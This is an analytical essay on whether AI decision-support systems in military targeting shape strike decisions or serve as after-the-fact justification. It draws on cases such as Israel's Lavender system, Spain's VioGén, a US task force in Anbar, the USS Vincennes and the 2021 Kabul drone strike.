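# Do AI targeting recommendations inform military decisions or justify decisions already made?

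## What is an AI targeting recommendation, and when is it only a justification?

A targeting recommendation is a computer system's proposal to attack a particular person, building or object, or its proposal for how to do so. It comes from a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and offers a person a recommendation, a ranking or a set of options that they may accept or reject. Armed forces used such systems for decades before the recent growth of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data, and their users often cannot follow how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution against the word "support", because it assumes that the software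 strengthens the human role.

In a hypothetical case, an officer approves a strike on a headquarters building. The officer's screen may show something like the sample card in *Targeting* (2018), slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW). The card has a target number, a weapon (the Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb), the kinds of intelligence behind the target (human sources and intercepted signals) and a casualty estimate that appears to read 250 by day and 12 by night. At the bottom is the instruction "Night time attack only". Staff can fill in such a card by hand, but in this case software proposed the building and filled in most of the fields. The dead turn out to be civilians, and an investigator opens the file some months later.

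Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that an investigator in such a case would want to know whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system. That question is about the quality of the evidence. It leaves open whether the officer would have approved the same strike if the software had proposed a different building or nothing at all. A recommendation's influence is the difference it made to that decision. If the commander had wanted to hit the headquarters for a week and had already assigned the aircraft, the influence may be close to zero, and the recommendation matters only afterwards, as the recorded justification. An officer's reliance on an output can be reasonable or rash whether or not the output changed the decision.

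### The targeting cycle

Armed forces reach an approval like this one through a routine called the targeting cycle. The six-phase version described here comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US targeting doctrine. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. Some of the details below may have changed, because the Pentagon has not released the new text, as the software company SoftwareSeni points out in its explainer *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*

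The targeting cycle begins with the commander setting out what the operation is meant to achieve, which kinds of target come first, what counts as identifying a target, and who may approve what. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that AI support for this phase is still more an aspiration than a practice, though computerised war games may indirectly shape the objectives.

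Next, analysts look for targets. They study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and ask which parts the enemy most needs. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder of intelligence, which grows as the work proceeds. Militaries reportedly already use decision-support systems at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun describe one method, which flags people whose daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Staff can also use software after they have a list of potential targets. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* summarises an unnamed US official's account of staff who give such a list to a generative AI system, ask it to set priorities, and then review the answer.

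Some candidate targets then go through vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether each target is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional, and the commander chooses it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of civilian use. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that vetting is meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Under US doctrine, then, a commander cannot treat a strike as jointly approved by the intelligence agencies. The 2018 text's account of vetting has no equally plain statement about software.

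After a candidate target is vetted, a board validates it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, with advice from military lawyers. Valid targets go onto a list, from which parts of the force nominate the ones they want struck in a given period.

Staff then match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should settle a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", but if the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the region, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. If the limit were ten deaths, raising the estimate from nine to eleven would move the decision from the local command to Washington. A program that calculates the estimate can therefore affect who decides, and how the strike is carried out, without ever proposing a target. On the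 sample card, the attack had to take place at night, presumably because of the gap between 250 and 12.

The commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list, and units receive their orders. During the strike phase, crews and staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a method, attack it and assess the result. Software can help by updating the target's location or showing which weapons are available. In the last phase, staff assess the damage, sometimes using image analysis, and may recommend a second attack.

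In the strike phase, people have to make most decisions about targets of opportunity on the spot, because these targets appear at short notice. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although staff may still change or cancel the strike. An investigator who looks only at the final approval of a planned strike will therefore find someone agreeing with an earlier choice, whether or not AI was involved. The process is meant to work this way, so that agreement is not a sign of bad faith.

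### Three levels of decision

The earlier choice can be made at any of three levels. The most general is a standing rule, set in advance for many cases, such as a score above which a person counts as a fighter, a daily quota of targets, or a permitted number of civilian deaths. The second is the nomination of a particular target, and the third is the approval of a particular strike. A recommendation may have great influence at one level and none at another, so asking whether "the AI" made the decision makes little sense without saying which decision.

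An invented example shows how far the levels can diverge. A headquarters has software that scores every adult in a district from 0 to 100 on how closely they resemble known fighters. At a threshold of 90, the software lists 2,000 people. The commander wants more targets and lowers the threshold to 80, which expands the list to 8,000. Neither the software nor the intelligence about the 6,000 new people has changed. An officer then receives one of the new names, looks at it for half a minute and approves it.

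The officer has deferred to the machine, accepting the recommendation because the system made it. Had the name not appeared, the officer would have approved nothing, so the software's influence on this strike was decisive. But the name appeared because the commander had changed the threshold. In applying that standing rule, both the software and the officer, who may never have heard about the change, carried out the commander's choice. If the investigator interviews only the officer, the case looks like excessive trust in a computer. The minutes of the meeting about the threshold would show that the commander changed it to get a longer list.

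People outside the chain of command can also set standing rules. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers and developers may have to choose general types or models of target well before anyone deploys a system. An engineer who decides that changing phones often counts towards the score has made a kind of targeting decision, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

### Four ways of misusing advice

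Research on how people handle advice describes three errors that could occur anywhere in the cycle. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might see children's clothes drying on the roof of a building that the software has labelled a barracks, and still pass it on as a barracks. Blanchard and Bruun worry most about this bias when people must decide quickly, because someone with only seconds has little besides the label to go on.

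Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject automated advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. A staff that has seen a program mistake a bus for a missile launcher may stop consulting it, even if it makes fewer such mistakes than they do.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust and remember whatever supports a view one already holds, so the source of advice matters less than its content. A commander who believes that a warehouse contains rockets carefully reads the report of lorries at night and skims the one about flour deliveries. If the same commander accepts software recommendations that support this belief and overrules those that do not, an observer might record automation bias in the first case and algorithm aversion in the second, although the prior belief explains both.

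Post hoc justification means explaining a decision afterward by citing a recommendation or data that did not cause it. For example, a commander orders a strike at noon, the system's output arrives at two, and the file wrongly gives the output as the basis for the order. The commander may be lying or may sincerely misremember the sequence of events. The timing doesn't show whether the target was lawful.

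### The difference from autonomous weapons

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) examines the Pentagon's definition, which covers a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A decision-support system need not be attached to a weapon. Its output goes to a person, and a false identification does harm only if that person believes and acts on it.

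Standing rules matter in both cases. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as applying generalised human decisions, made in advance, to the particular things they encounter. The threshold of 80 in the example above is the same kind of decision. The officer on the night shift distinguishes the two arrangements, and if the officer approves every name in turn, Blanchard and Bruun would call the software a de facto autonomous weapon.

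The same weapon can be used with or without an operator deciding whether to fire. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target, according to Just Security.

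US policy has so far concentrated on weapons. A House draft of a 2026 defence bill would extend it to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. "Materially influence" is the hardest of these terms to apply, because someone would have to establish what the decision would have been without the system.

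### The rival claims

Armed forces say that the systems inform human judgment. During the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces used Palantir's Maven software to find and process targets, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas in a statement that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. One practical argument for this position is that sensors now collect more than analysts can read, and a program that filters the material can leave people more time to think about what remains. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in the Iran campaign, even as AI changed how that judgment worked.

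Critics doubt that human approval adds much. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that a system that generates finished target profiles deprives operators of the context they need to judge whether an attack is lawful, so their approval lends the system legitimacy without adding a real assessment. Villar does not extend this argument to tools that only display information. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since an officer can in principle check the material behind the profile, but there may not be time to do so. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Israel's use of two systems in Gaza, Lavender and the Gospel, has drawn similar criticism.

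Another criticism, the reverse of Villar's, is that commanders use the recommendation to legitimise a strike, or a whole campaign of strikes, that they already favour, by making their preference look like a finding. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about passive operators, because the system has a great deal of influence over operators who approve whatever it proposes and almost none over a commander who uses it as cover. Both criticisms can be true of the same strike only if they apply to different people or different levels, as with the night-shift officer and the commander who lowered the threshold. Hegseth's statement is compatible with either criticism, since a person makes the decision in both.

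## Why does a high approval rate not show which is happening?

Arguments about whether people really control a decision-support system often rely on how frequently they accept its output. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Officers can overrule the score, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure, from a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this figure that the decision is "being left to an algorithm".

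That may be true, but the 95% figure alone does not establish it. Officers who never saw the score might have reached the same one in most cases. Officers who read every file closely would also keep 95% of the scores if 95% of them were sound. Eticas reports, in a text in the AI Incident Database, that officers raise the score in only 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. The effect of overwork is better evidence. Overwork does not make the scores more accurate, so some of the extra agreement probably comes from officers who did not check. Sources in the Spanish ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article in the AI Incident Database. Interviews, however many, could not establish what the officers would have decided without a score.

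### Influence and sensitivity to soundness

An investigator needs two comparisons. One gives the recommendation's influence:

influence = P(strike | recommended) − P(strike | same target, recommendation withheld)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The comparison has to be for the same target. If officers strike 95% of the buildings the software lists and 5% of those it leaves off, the 90-point gap may only mean that the officers and the software rely on the same intercepted calls.

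The other comparison gives sensitivity to soundness, which is how much approval depends on the quality of the evidence:

sensitivity to soundness = P(approval | well-supported case) − P(approval | unsound case)

A case is well supported if the evidence available at the time justified the strike. An officer can approve a poorly supported case and still hit a real headquarters by luck. Measuring either quantity reliably usually takes a deliberate test, such as withholding some recommendations or planting known errors among them.

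In a hypothetical example, a system recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of which are unsound, and units strike every target an officer approves. Officers in four headquarters each approve 950 of the 1,000.

| Pattern | Approval rate | Strike rate with recommendation withheld | Influence | Approval of unsound cases | Sensitivity to soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed decision | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 10% | 89 points |
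| Deference | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 90% | 5 points |
| Ratification | 95% | 93% | 2 points | 90% | 5 points |
| Independent agreement | 95% | 93% | 2 points | 10% | 89 points |

Officers who check the evidence approve 945 of the 950 sound cases and 5 of the 50 unsound ones. Officers who do not check approve 905 sound cases and 45 unsound ones. Both groups approve 950 of the 1,000 cases, so no one could tell the four headquarters apart by approval rate alone.

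In an informed decision, the software flags a building that the staff had missed, and the officer reads the intercepts and finds them convincing. An officer who defers approves the same recommendation without reading the intercepts. Ratification means accepting a recommendation that matches a choice already made, whatever the evidence. For example, a commander who has wanted to strike the building for a week approves the recommendation after barely looking at the file. In independent agreement, the staff had already identified the building through a sound check of their own, so the recommendation adds little except perhaps confidence.

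The approval rate puts a limit on sensitivity if someone knows how often the system is wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were unsound and officers approved 950, they rejected only 50, so they approved at least half of the unsound ones. A similar calculation doesn't give a useful limit on influence.

A lower approval rate would not be reassuring by itself. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight. For example, a commander who rejected every recommendation outside a favoured district would make many corrections. The paper recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates.

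### Agreement without influence

A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court found that a judge often agreed with a scoring tool's recommendations even without seeing them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied decisions in Dane County on whether to release arrested people without a deposit or to demand cash bail. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, and the researchers chose at random the cases in which the judge saw it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points.

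According to the published counts, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge demanded it 51.6% of the time after seeing the recommendation and 43.3% of the time without seeing it, so influence as defined above was about 8 points. The judge's error rate did not change. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on courts and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Influence could be much larger in a strike cell than in a bail hearing, because officers there may have little information besides what the software provides.

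Researchers who study advice account for this problem in how they define reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it as the probability that a person follows the AI when the person's own answer was different, so reliance is undefined when the two answers already match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and excluded several others that used only measures such as accuracy, agreement or switched decisions.

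Researchers can record a person's own answer before showing the advice, or estimate it from a comparable group that decides without advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods and calculates acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice, which comes close to measuring influence and sensitivity together.

### Two meanings of "rubber stamp"

People use "rubber stamp" for both deference and ratification, since in each an official approves without a real check. The phrase therefore doesn't settle which happened with Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to report that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. SpaceWar reports that one officer claimed to have "zero added value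 as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". On this reading, people deferred to the system's output. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the technology reporter Brian Merchant argues that AI gives armies a rationale "to assert an agenda they already had", which is much closer to ratification. The IDF, Israel's military, describes tools that make analysis "more informed and precise".

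If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check is strong evidence of low sensitivity, because a man the system listed by mistake would nearly always pass it. But it isn't evidence about influence, since an officer can hurry either because he trusts the software or because his superiors want the strike anyway.

The difference affects how much changing the software would help. In the invented example, switching it off would prevent 650 strikes at the headquarters where officers defer and 20 at the one where the commander ratifies. Making it more accurate would also help more where officers defer, because they approve nearly everything it lists. A commander who has already chosen a building will usually strike it even if the improved software leaves it off the list.

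*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several interventions against rubber-stamping, including making people judge a case before they see the recommendation, requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, leaving enough time for deliberation, and auditing a sample of agreements. Most of these work better against deference to the software than against ratification of a decision already made. A commander who has wanted to strike a building for a week can easily record that judgment first, and will then take the software's agreement as confirmation. The record would at least show that the commander made the choice before seeing the recommendation. Preventing a bad strike probably requires a reviewer who does not share the commander's preference and has the authority to stop it.

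People can defer to an AI for more than one reason. Guo and colleagues distinguish following an AI too often from following it in the wrong cases, and point out that two people can accept the same share of its advice with very different results. Accuracy figures may be all that someone who overestimates the system needs, but a person who has those figures and doesn't make the effort to check the evidence may need better incentives, or a procedure that forces them to think about each case.

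### How a preference can shape the recommendation

In practice, a commander can often affect what the software recommends, so the recommendation may not be an outside opinion as it is in the example so far. The commander's agreement with it is then weaker evidence than it looks.

A listing is evidence for a target only to the extent that the software is more likely to list real targets than false ones. Suppose it lists 80% of real headquarters and 8% of ordinary buildings. A listing then multiplies the odds that a building is a headquarters by ten. But suppose the staff want one particular building, and each time it doesn't appear, they change the dates or search terms and try again. If the runs were independent, an ordinary building would have a 57% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts, and a real headquarters would be almost certain to appear. The listing would then multiply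 the odds by less than two. Real runs would resemble one another, so repeated searching would usually weaken the evidence less than this, but someone who reads only the successful search in the file cannot correct for the failed ones.

The results of even a single search depend on what the staff ask for. If they ask for possible headquarters anywhere in a district, the software can propose a building that nobody had considered, but if they ask for links between the enemy and a building they have already chosen, it can return only links or nothing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likens Israel's software to a specialty search engine tailored to its user, and warns that gathering data in this way is not yet analysis.

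Commanders can also change the score above which a person can be marked as a target. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), Israeli officers reportedly set this threshold for Lavender. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets they attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors kept demanding more targets.

People can shape the result earlier, when they label the training data. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to armed groups and then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. Whoever decides what counts as membership therefore helps decide who gets a high score. A source who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that they applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil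 defence workers. The source thought this made the system more likely to select civilians with similar communication patterns.

Staff can also look for evidence after choosing a person. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls. An intelligence officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army needs to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". The officer also said that almost nobody in the territories is now "clean" in the intelligence records. If so, finding something incriminating about a particular person is weak evidence, because a search on nearly anyone would find something. This is one anonymous officer's account, and other sources credited the archive with preventing attacks. The example also involves an archive rather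 than targeting recommendations, though staff could search a targeting system in the same way.

Hiding the finished recommendation from the final approver would not reveal any of these influences on the recommendation. To detect them, an investigator would need to compare the listing with the result of a search by someone who had no stake in the answer.

### Options that never appear

Both measures also leave out every target that the software did not display. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander. The system searches the imagery, filters out competing hypotheses and displays a single best target, which the commander can only approve or reject. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give them too little weight. In 2003, for instance,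 the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries had contrary human observations but trusted the automated classifications over them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

Talbert's example of a missing option comes from a training exercise. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to track a role-player who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with head lowered, and it ranked that camera's footage lower. After another sensor suggested the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof that such failures are common.

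Suppose software finds ten possible target buildings and displays one. The approval rate leaves out the other nine, and so does the influence formula, which compares strikes on a displayed target with and without the recommendation. To learn what the filtering changed, someone would have to give the unfiltered material to a separate team and see which building, if any, that team chose to strike.

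Human staffs also choose which options a commander sees, but the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that ranking and narrowing information constrain independent judgment even when people keep the formal authority to decide. Talbert accepts machine speed for missile defence, where seconds count, but for slower strikes wants doctrine to define when systems must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or their own uncertainty. Training officers to be sceptical would not be enough, because a sceptical officer still cannot consider a building the system never shows. The rule would need some enforcement, since a staff that favours one building could present it alongside nine obviously bad alternatives.

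### Mixed cases

Real headquarters will mix the four patterns. Suppose the commander had already chosen 600 of the 1,000 targets and officers defer on the other 400. If the recommendations were withheld, the strike rate would fall to about 68%. The average influence would be 27 points, but that average would not be accurate for either group. An investigator would therefore do better to calculate both measures separately for each kind of target and each level of decision.

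A recommendation can also partly inform and partly justify a single decision. A commander who leans towards a strike may need the software's listing to overcome a lawyer's doubts. The commander's preference came first, but the strike would not have happened without the listing.

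## Did armed forces read data to fit their plans before they had AI?

Long before AI, organisations used information to defend choices they had already made. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March asked why firms and public agencies gather so much more information than they use. People in these organisations collect reports and ignore them, ask for more before reading what they have, and assemble much of the justification for a decision after making it. These habits would make little sense if the only purpose of information were to improve decisions.

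Feldman and March attribute part of this to incentives. The manager who requests a report rarely pays for it, and after a bad outcome someone can usually find a missing fact that seems to have mattered, so it is safer to ask for too much information than too little. Appearances explain much of the rest. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the decision-maker consulted evidence. The volume of information then becomes a measure of competence, as the blog Eight to Late (2012) explains in discussing the paper.

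An investigator could look for signs that a headquarters uses intelligence to justify decisions it has already made. Staff who use intelligence to decide will ask for it before choosing, and will sometimes drop a target because of it. Those who use it mainly to show that they decided rationally will keep asking after the choice and leave much of what arrives unread. Late requests and unread reports aren't conclusive, since a late request may be a real last check and careful staff also collect reports that turn out to be useless.

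*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) divides this symbolic use of knowledge into two kinds. An organisation can use expertise to show that it is competent and deserves its budget and powers, as an army might by demonstrating its targeting software to visiting politicians. It can also use expertise to support a particular position against opponents, as an officer might by showing a doubtful lawyer a high score for one building. Boswell expects the second use where people disagree about a decision but accept technical evidence as a way to settle it. In those cases, she expects senior officials to help choose what the experts study and to publicise the findings that suit them, but to take little interest in the methods. Boswell tested these ideas on the European Commission's immigration department, which she chose because symbolic use seemed especially likely there.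 The case therefore shows that the pattern is possible, but is little evidence of how common it is.

Boswell also expects organisations judged by their results to use knowledge more practically than those judged by their statements. Armed forces should therefore use it practically, but this assumes a unit can tell what its results are, and at least one American unit in Iraq could not.

### A raiding unit in Anbar

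*Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes six months in 2007 and 2008 with a US special operations task force in Anbar, a province of western Iraq. Navy SEALs, the US Navy's commandos, ran the task force of about 400 people. By then violence in the province had fallen to its lowest level since the start of the war, and the 30,000 or so marines there were concentrating on security, reconstruction and local politics. The task force had its own chain of command and could choose its own missions, and it mostly chose raids. It carried out over 200 of them, more than one a day on average, and captured over 300 people.

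Targeting is supposed to start with the commander's guidance, but Lindsay found that the task force's three subordinate units in Anbar started with men they already had in mind, whose names came from earlier SEAL teams, marines, Iraqi militias or informants. Headquarters guidance then provided "a retroactive legitimation" of those targets. Headquarters also divided its list of top ten targets evenly among the units to avoid seeming to favour any of them, although the insurgency was more active in some of their areas than in others.

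At each step in handling the intelligence on a man, the staff tended to keep what helped a raid. SEALs with little intelligence experience ran the informants and asked them mainly about suspected targets. Some of the informants' reports were vague enough to fit almost any Iraqi man. The informants also talked about local politics, but the SEALs kept that information in separate computer systems or never wrote it down. Junior staff watched the drone video and saved clips in folders named after the current target, so nobody could later search the clips by place.

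Analysts then drew diagrams of who knew whom. A line labelled "associated" could make a delivery boy look like an accomplice, and a diagram full of such lines helped persuade headquarters to accept a target. The last product was a set of PowerPoint slides called a target intelligence package, which introduced the man, summarised the case against him and left out most of the doubts about the sources. The analysts mostly censored themselves, and operators rarely ordered anyone to suppress a doubt. Analysts did this partly because producing targets let them share in the hunt. The hours already spent on a man also made him seem more important.

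The approval stage is the best evidence that the intelligence did not decide whether a raid took place. Units tended to submit their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to object. If headquarters questioned the intelligence, the unit could instead justify the raid as a useful "confidence mission" for the Iraqi troops taking part. Units also had to predict in each plan how the raid would affect local opinion, and they nearly always wrote that it would "disrupt the insurgency" and "send a message", without saying what the message was. The task force's legal officer looked for ways to approve missions, whereas the previous one had looked for reasons to stop them. When the commander refused a raid, the reason was more likely to be danger to US troops than weak intelligence.

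After a raid, the unit sent round slides with photographs of the captured men and weapons. If it had caught the intended target, it labelled him "Jackpot". The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no field for the target's name, so nobody could easily work out how often the raids caught the right person. Some SEALs treated the raid itself as evidence of a prisoner's guilt. When interrogators got nothing from a prisoner, SEALs were reluctant to consider that he might be innocent, and asked "why would we risk our lives to get this guy" if he knew nothing. The men at the top of the target list when Lindsay arrived were still at the top at the end.

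Intelligence, such as a signal from a known mobile phone, could determine which man the SEALs went after and on which night. It had much less effect on whether they spent the night on a raid or met with a tribal leader instead. A study that measured its influence only on individual raids could therefore have found a large effect and missed that the unit was going to raid somebody anyway.

Lindsay thinks the task force's members wanted to win the war, and he does not accuse them of cheating. He blames much of the problem on what he calls data friction, the effort it takes to find, move and combine records. The file server held over a million files, and about half of the new ones each day were copies. People fixed the problems that got in the way of raids and tolerated the rest. The unit could count raids, weapons and prisoners, but it had no comparable way to tell whether it was weakening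 the insurgency or helping it recruit.

All of this depends on one observer with a stake in the argument. Lindsay was a reservist and an academic whose job in the task force was tribal engagement, the main alternative to raiding, and he acknowledges the bias. He could not record conversations, left out classified details, and does not say how many of the 300 prisoners were the wrong people. He also does not compare the unit with one that had better records or a different commander. Many writers credit similar raids by a better-resourced command with crippling the insurgency in Iraq. His account is probably most reliable on procedures, such as the missing name in the spreadsheet, because other members of the unit could confirm or deny them.

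### Expectation aboard the USS Vincennes

The SEALs in Anbar had a preference, whereas the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had no wish to shoot down an airliner but expected an attack. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system.

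The first mistake was reporting the airliner as a possible F-14 fighter. An operator's equipment was still set to read transponder codes from aircraft around the runway at Bandar Abbas, and it picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground there. The operator attributed that code to the airliner. The report was easy to believe because the crew had heard that Iran had just moved F-14s to that airport and that an attack was likely around the Fourth of July.

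Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards them, and some put it at about 7,800 feet. The tapes show it climbing throughout, reaching nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, and the system never recorded the military code for it. The investigators, advised by navy medical staff, concluded that the crew member relaying the altitudes had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a story in which a fighter was attacking. They called this "scenario fulfillment". They also thought that the captain might not have fired if the computer system had been his only source of tactical information.

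*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later navy history, gives a less psychological explanation for the altitude report. The ship's system first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using. According to Cox, the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending. It was, but the number now belonged to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this possibility.

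The 1988 investigation found no mix-up of tracks, but this does not rule out Cox's account, because the finding was about whether two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and not whether someone asked about 4474. The investigators' timeline also has a British warship reporting 4474 as a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman about three minutes before the launch. If Cox is right, the crew received a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft more than they overrode a correct one. Expectation would then mainly explain why so few of them noticed that the answer did not match their own screens.

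The altitude may not have changed the decision. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the Department of Defense report but doubted that the altitude alone had settled the decision, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

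The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had a less capable radar, but he saw the same aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner. Cox reports that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture. The Vincennes crew, however, were acting on something other than the Aegis data.

### The Kabul strike and the plan that followed

A US drone struck a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after an Islamic State attack killed 13 US troops at the city's airport. The team directing the strike believed the car contained explosives and Islamic State fighters, but the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Stars and Stripes reports that the Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

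Said explained that the team could have read the intelligence as signs of an attack or as harmless, and that it had taken each new piece as further evidence of an attack. His investigators found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking hard for one. Officials kept to the same reading after the strike, citing secondary explosions as a sign that the car had been carrying bombs. Further analysis concluded that propane tanks could have caused these explosions. The military never found the Corolla it had been looking for.

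Said found no violation of the law of war and called the team's conclusions mistaken but "not unreasonable". Human Rights Watch (2022) describes the killings as unlawful. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how much of the intelligence contradicted the team's conclusions, which matters a good deal in judging whether they were reasonable.

Said recommended that strike teams adopt procedures against confirmation bias and share what they see more widely, so that somebody asks "what else could it be?" He also wanted a review of how teams check for civilians. A year after the strike, the Department of Defense took up the idea in its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022). The plan included red teaming, in which people are assigned to argue against the conclusion everyone else has reached, to "avoid mistaken target identifications". Human Rights Watch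 reported that the plan would also include training against confirmation bias. CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, called the plan an unprecedented commitment.

The plan also set up a centre to study civilian harm and help commands prevent it. The centre was to start with about 30 staff, grow to 50 to 70, and reach full capability in the 2025 fiscal year. Early in 2025, after Hegseth took over the Pentagon, the department moved to close it. That March, CERL (2025), an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that the civilian harm efforts "will not survive unless they are refocused". CERL supported continuing them but accepted the critics' point that troops who misunderstood the guidance might hold back more than necessary.

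A red team could plausibly have helped in Kabul, where a second person watching only for civilians might have seen the child. It would have been of little use aboard the Vincennes, where the captain had less than four minutes to decide. In Anbar it would have needed the power to stop a raid, because headquarters already had people who could object and the units had an answer to their objections.

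### What AI adds

The staff in Anbar read data to fit their plans using PowerPoint, spreadsheets and drone video, so armed forces did not need AI to do this. AI could still make it easier, partly because there is so much data to search. US drones recorded over 200,000 hours of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007, and the task force had no automated way to find anything in it. Software that can search such an archive would help an analyst check whether a suspect visits a bomb workshop. It would help just as much if the analyst only wanted something to hold against the suspect. An Israeli intelligence officer said the archive of Palestinians' phone calls was used for that purpose.

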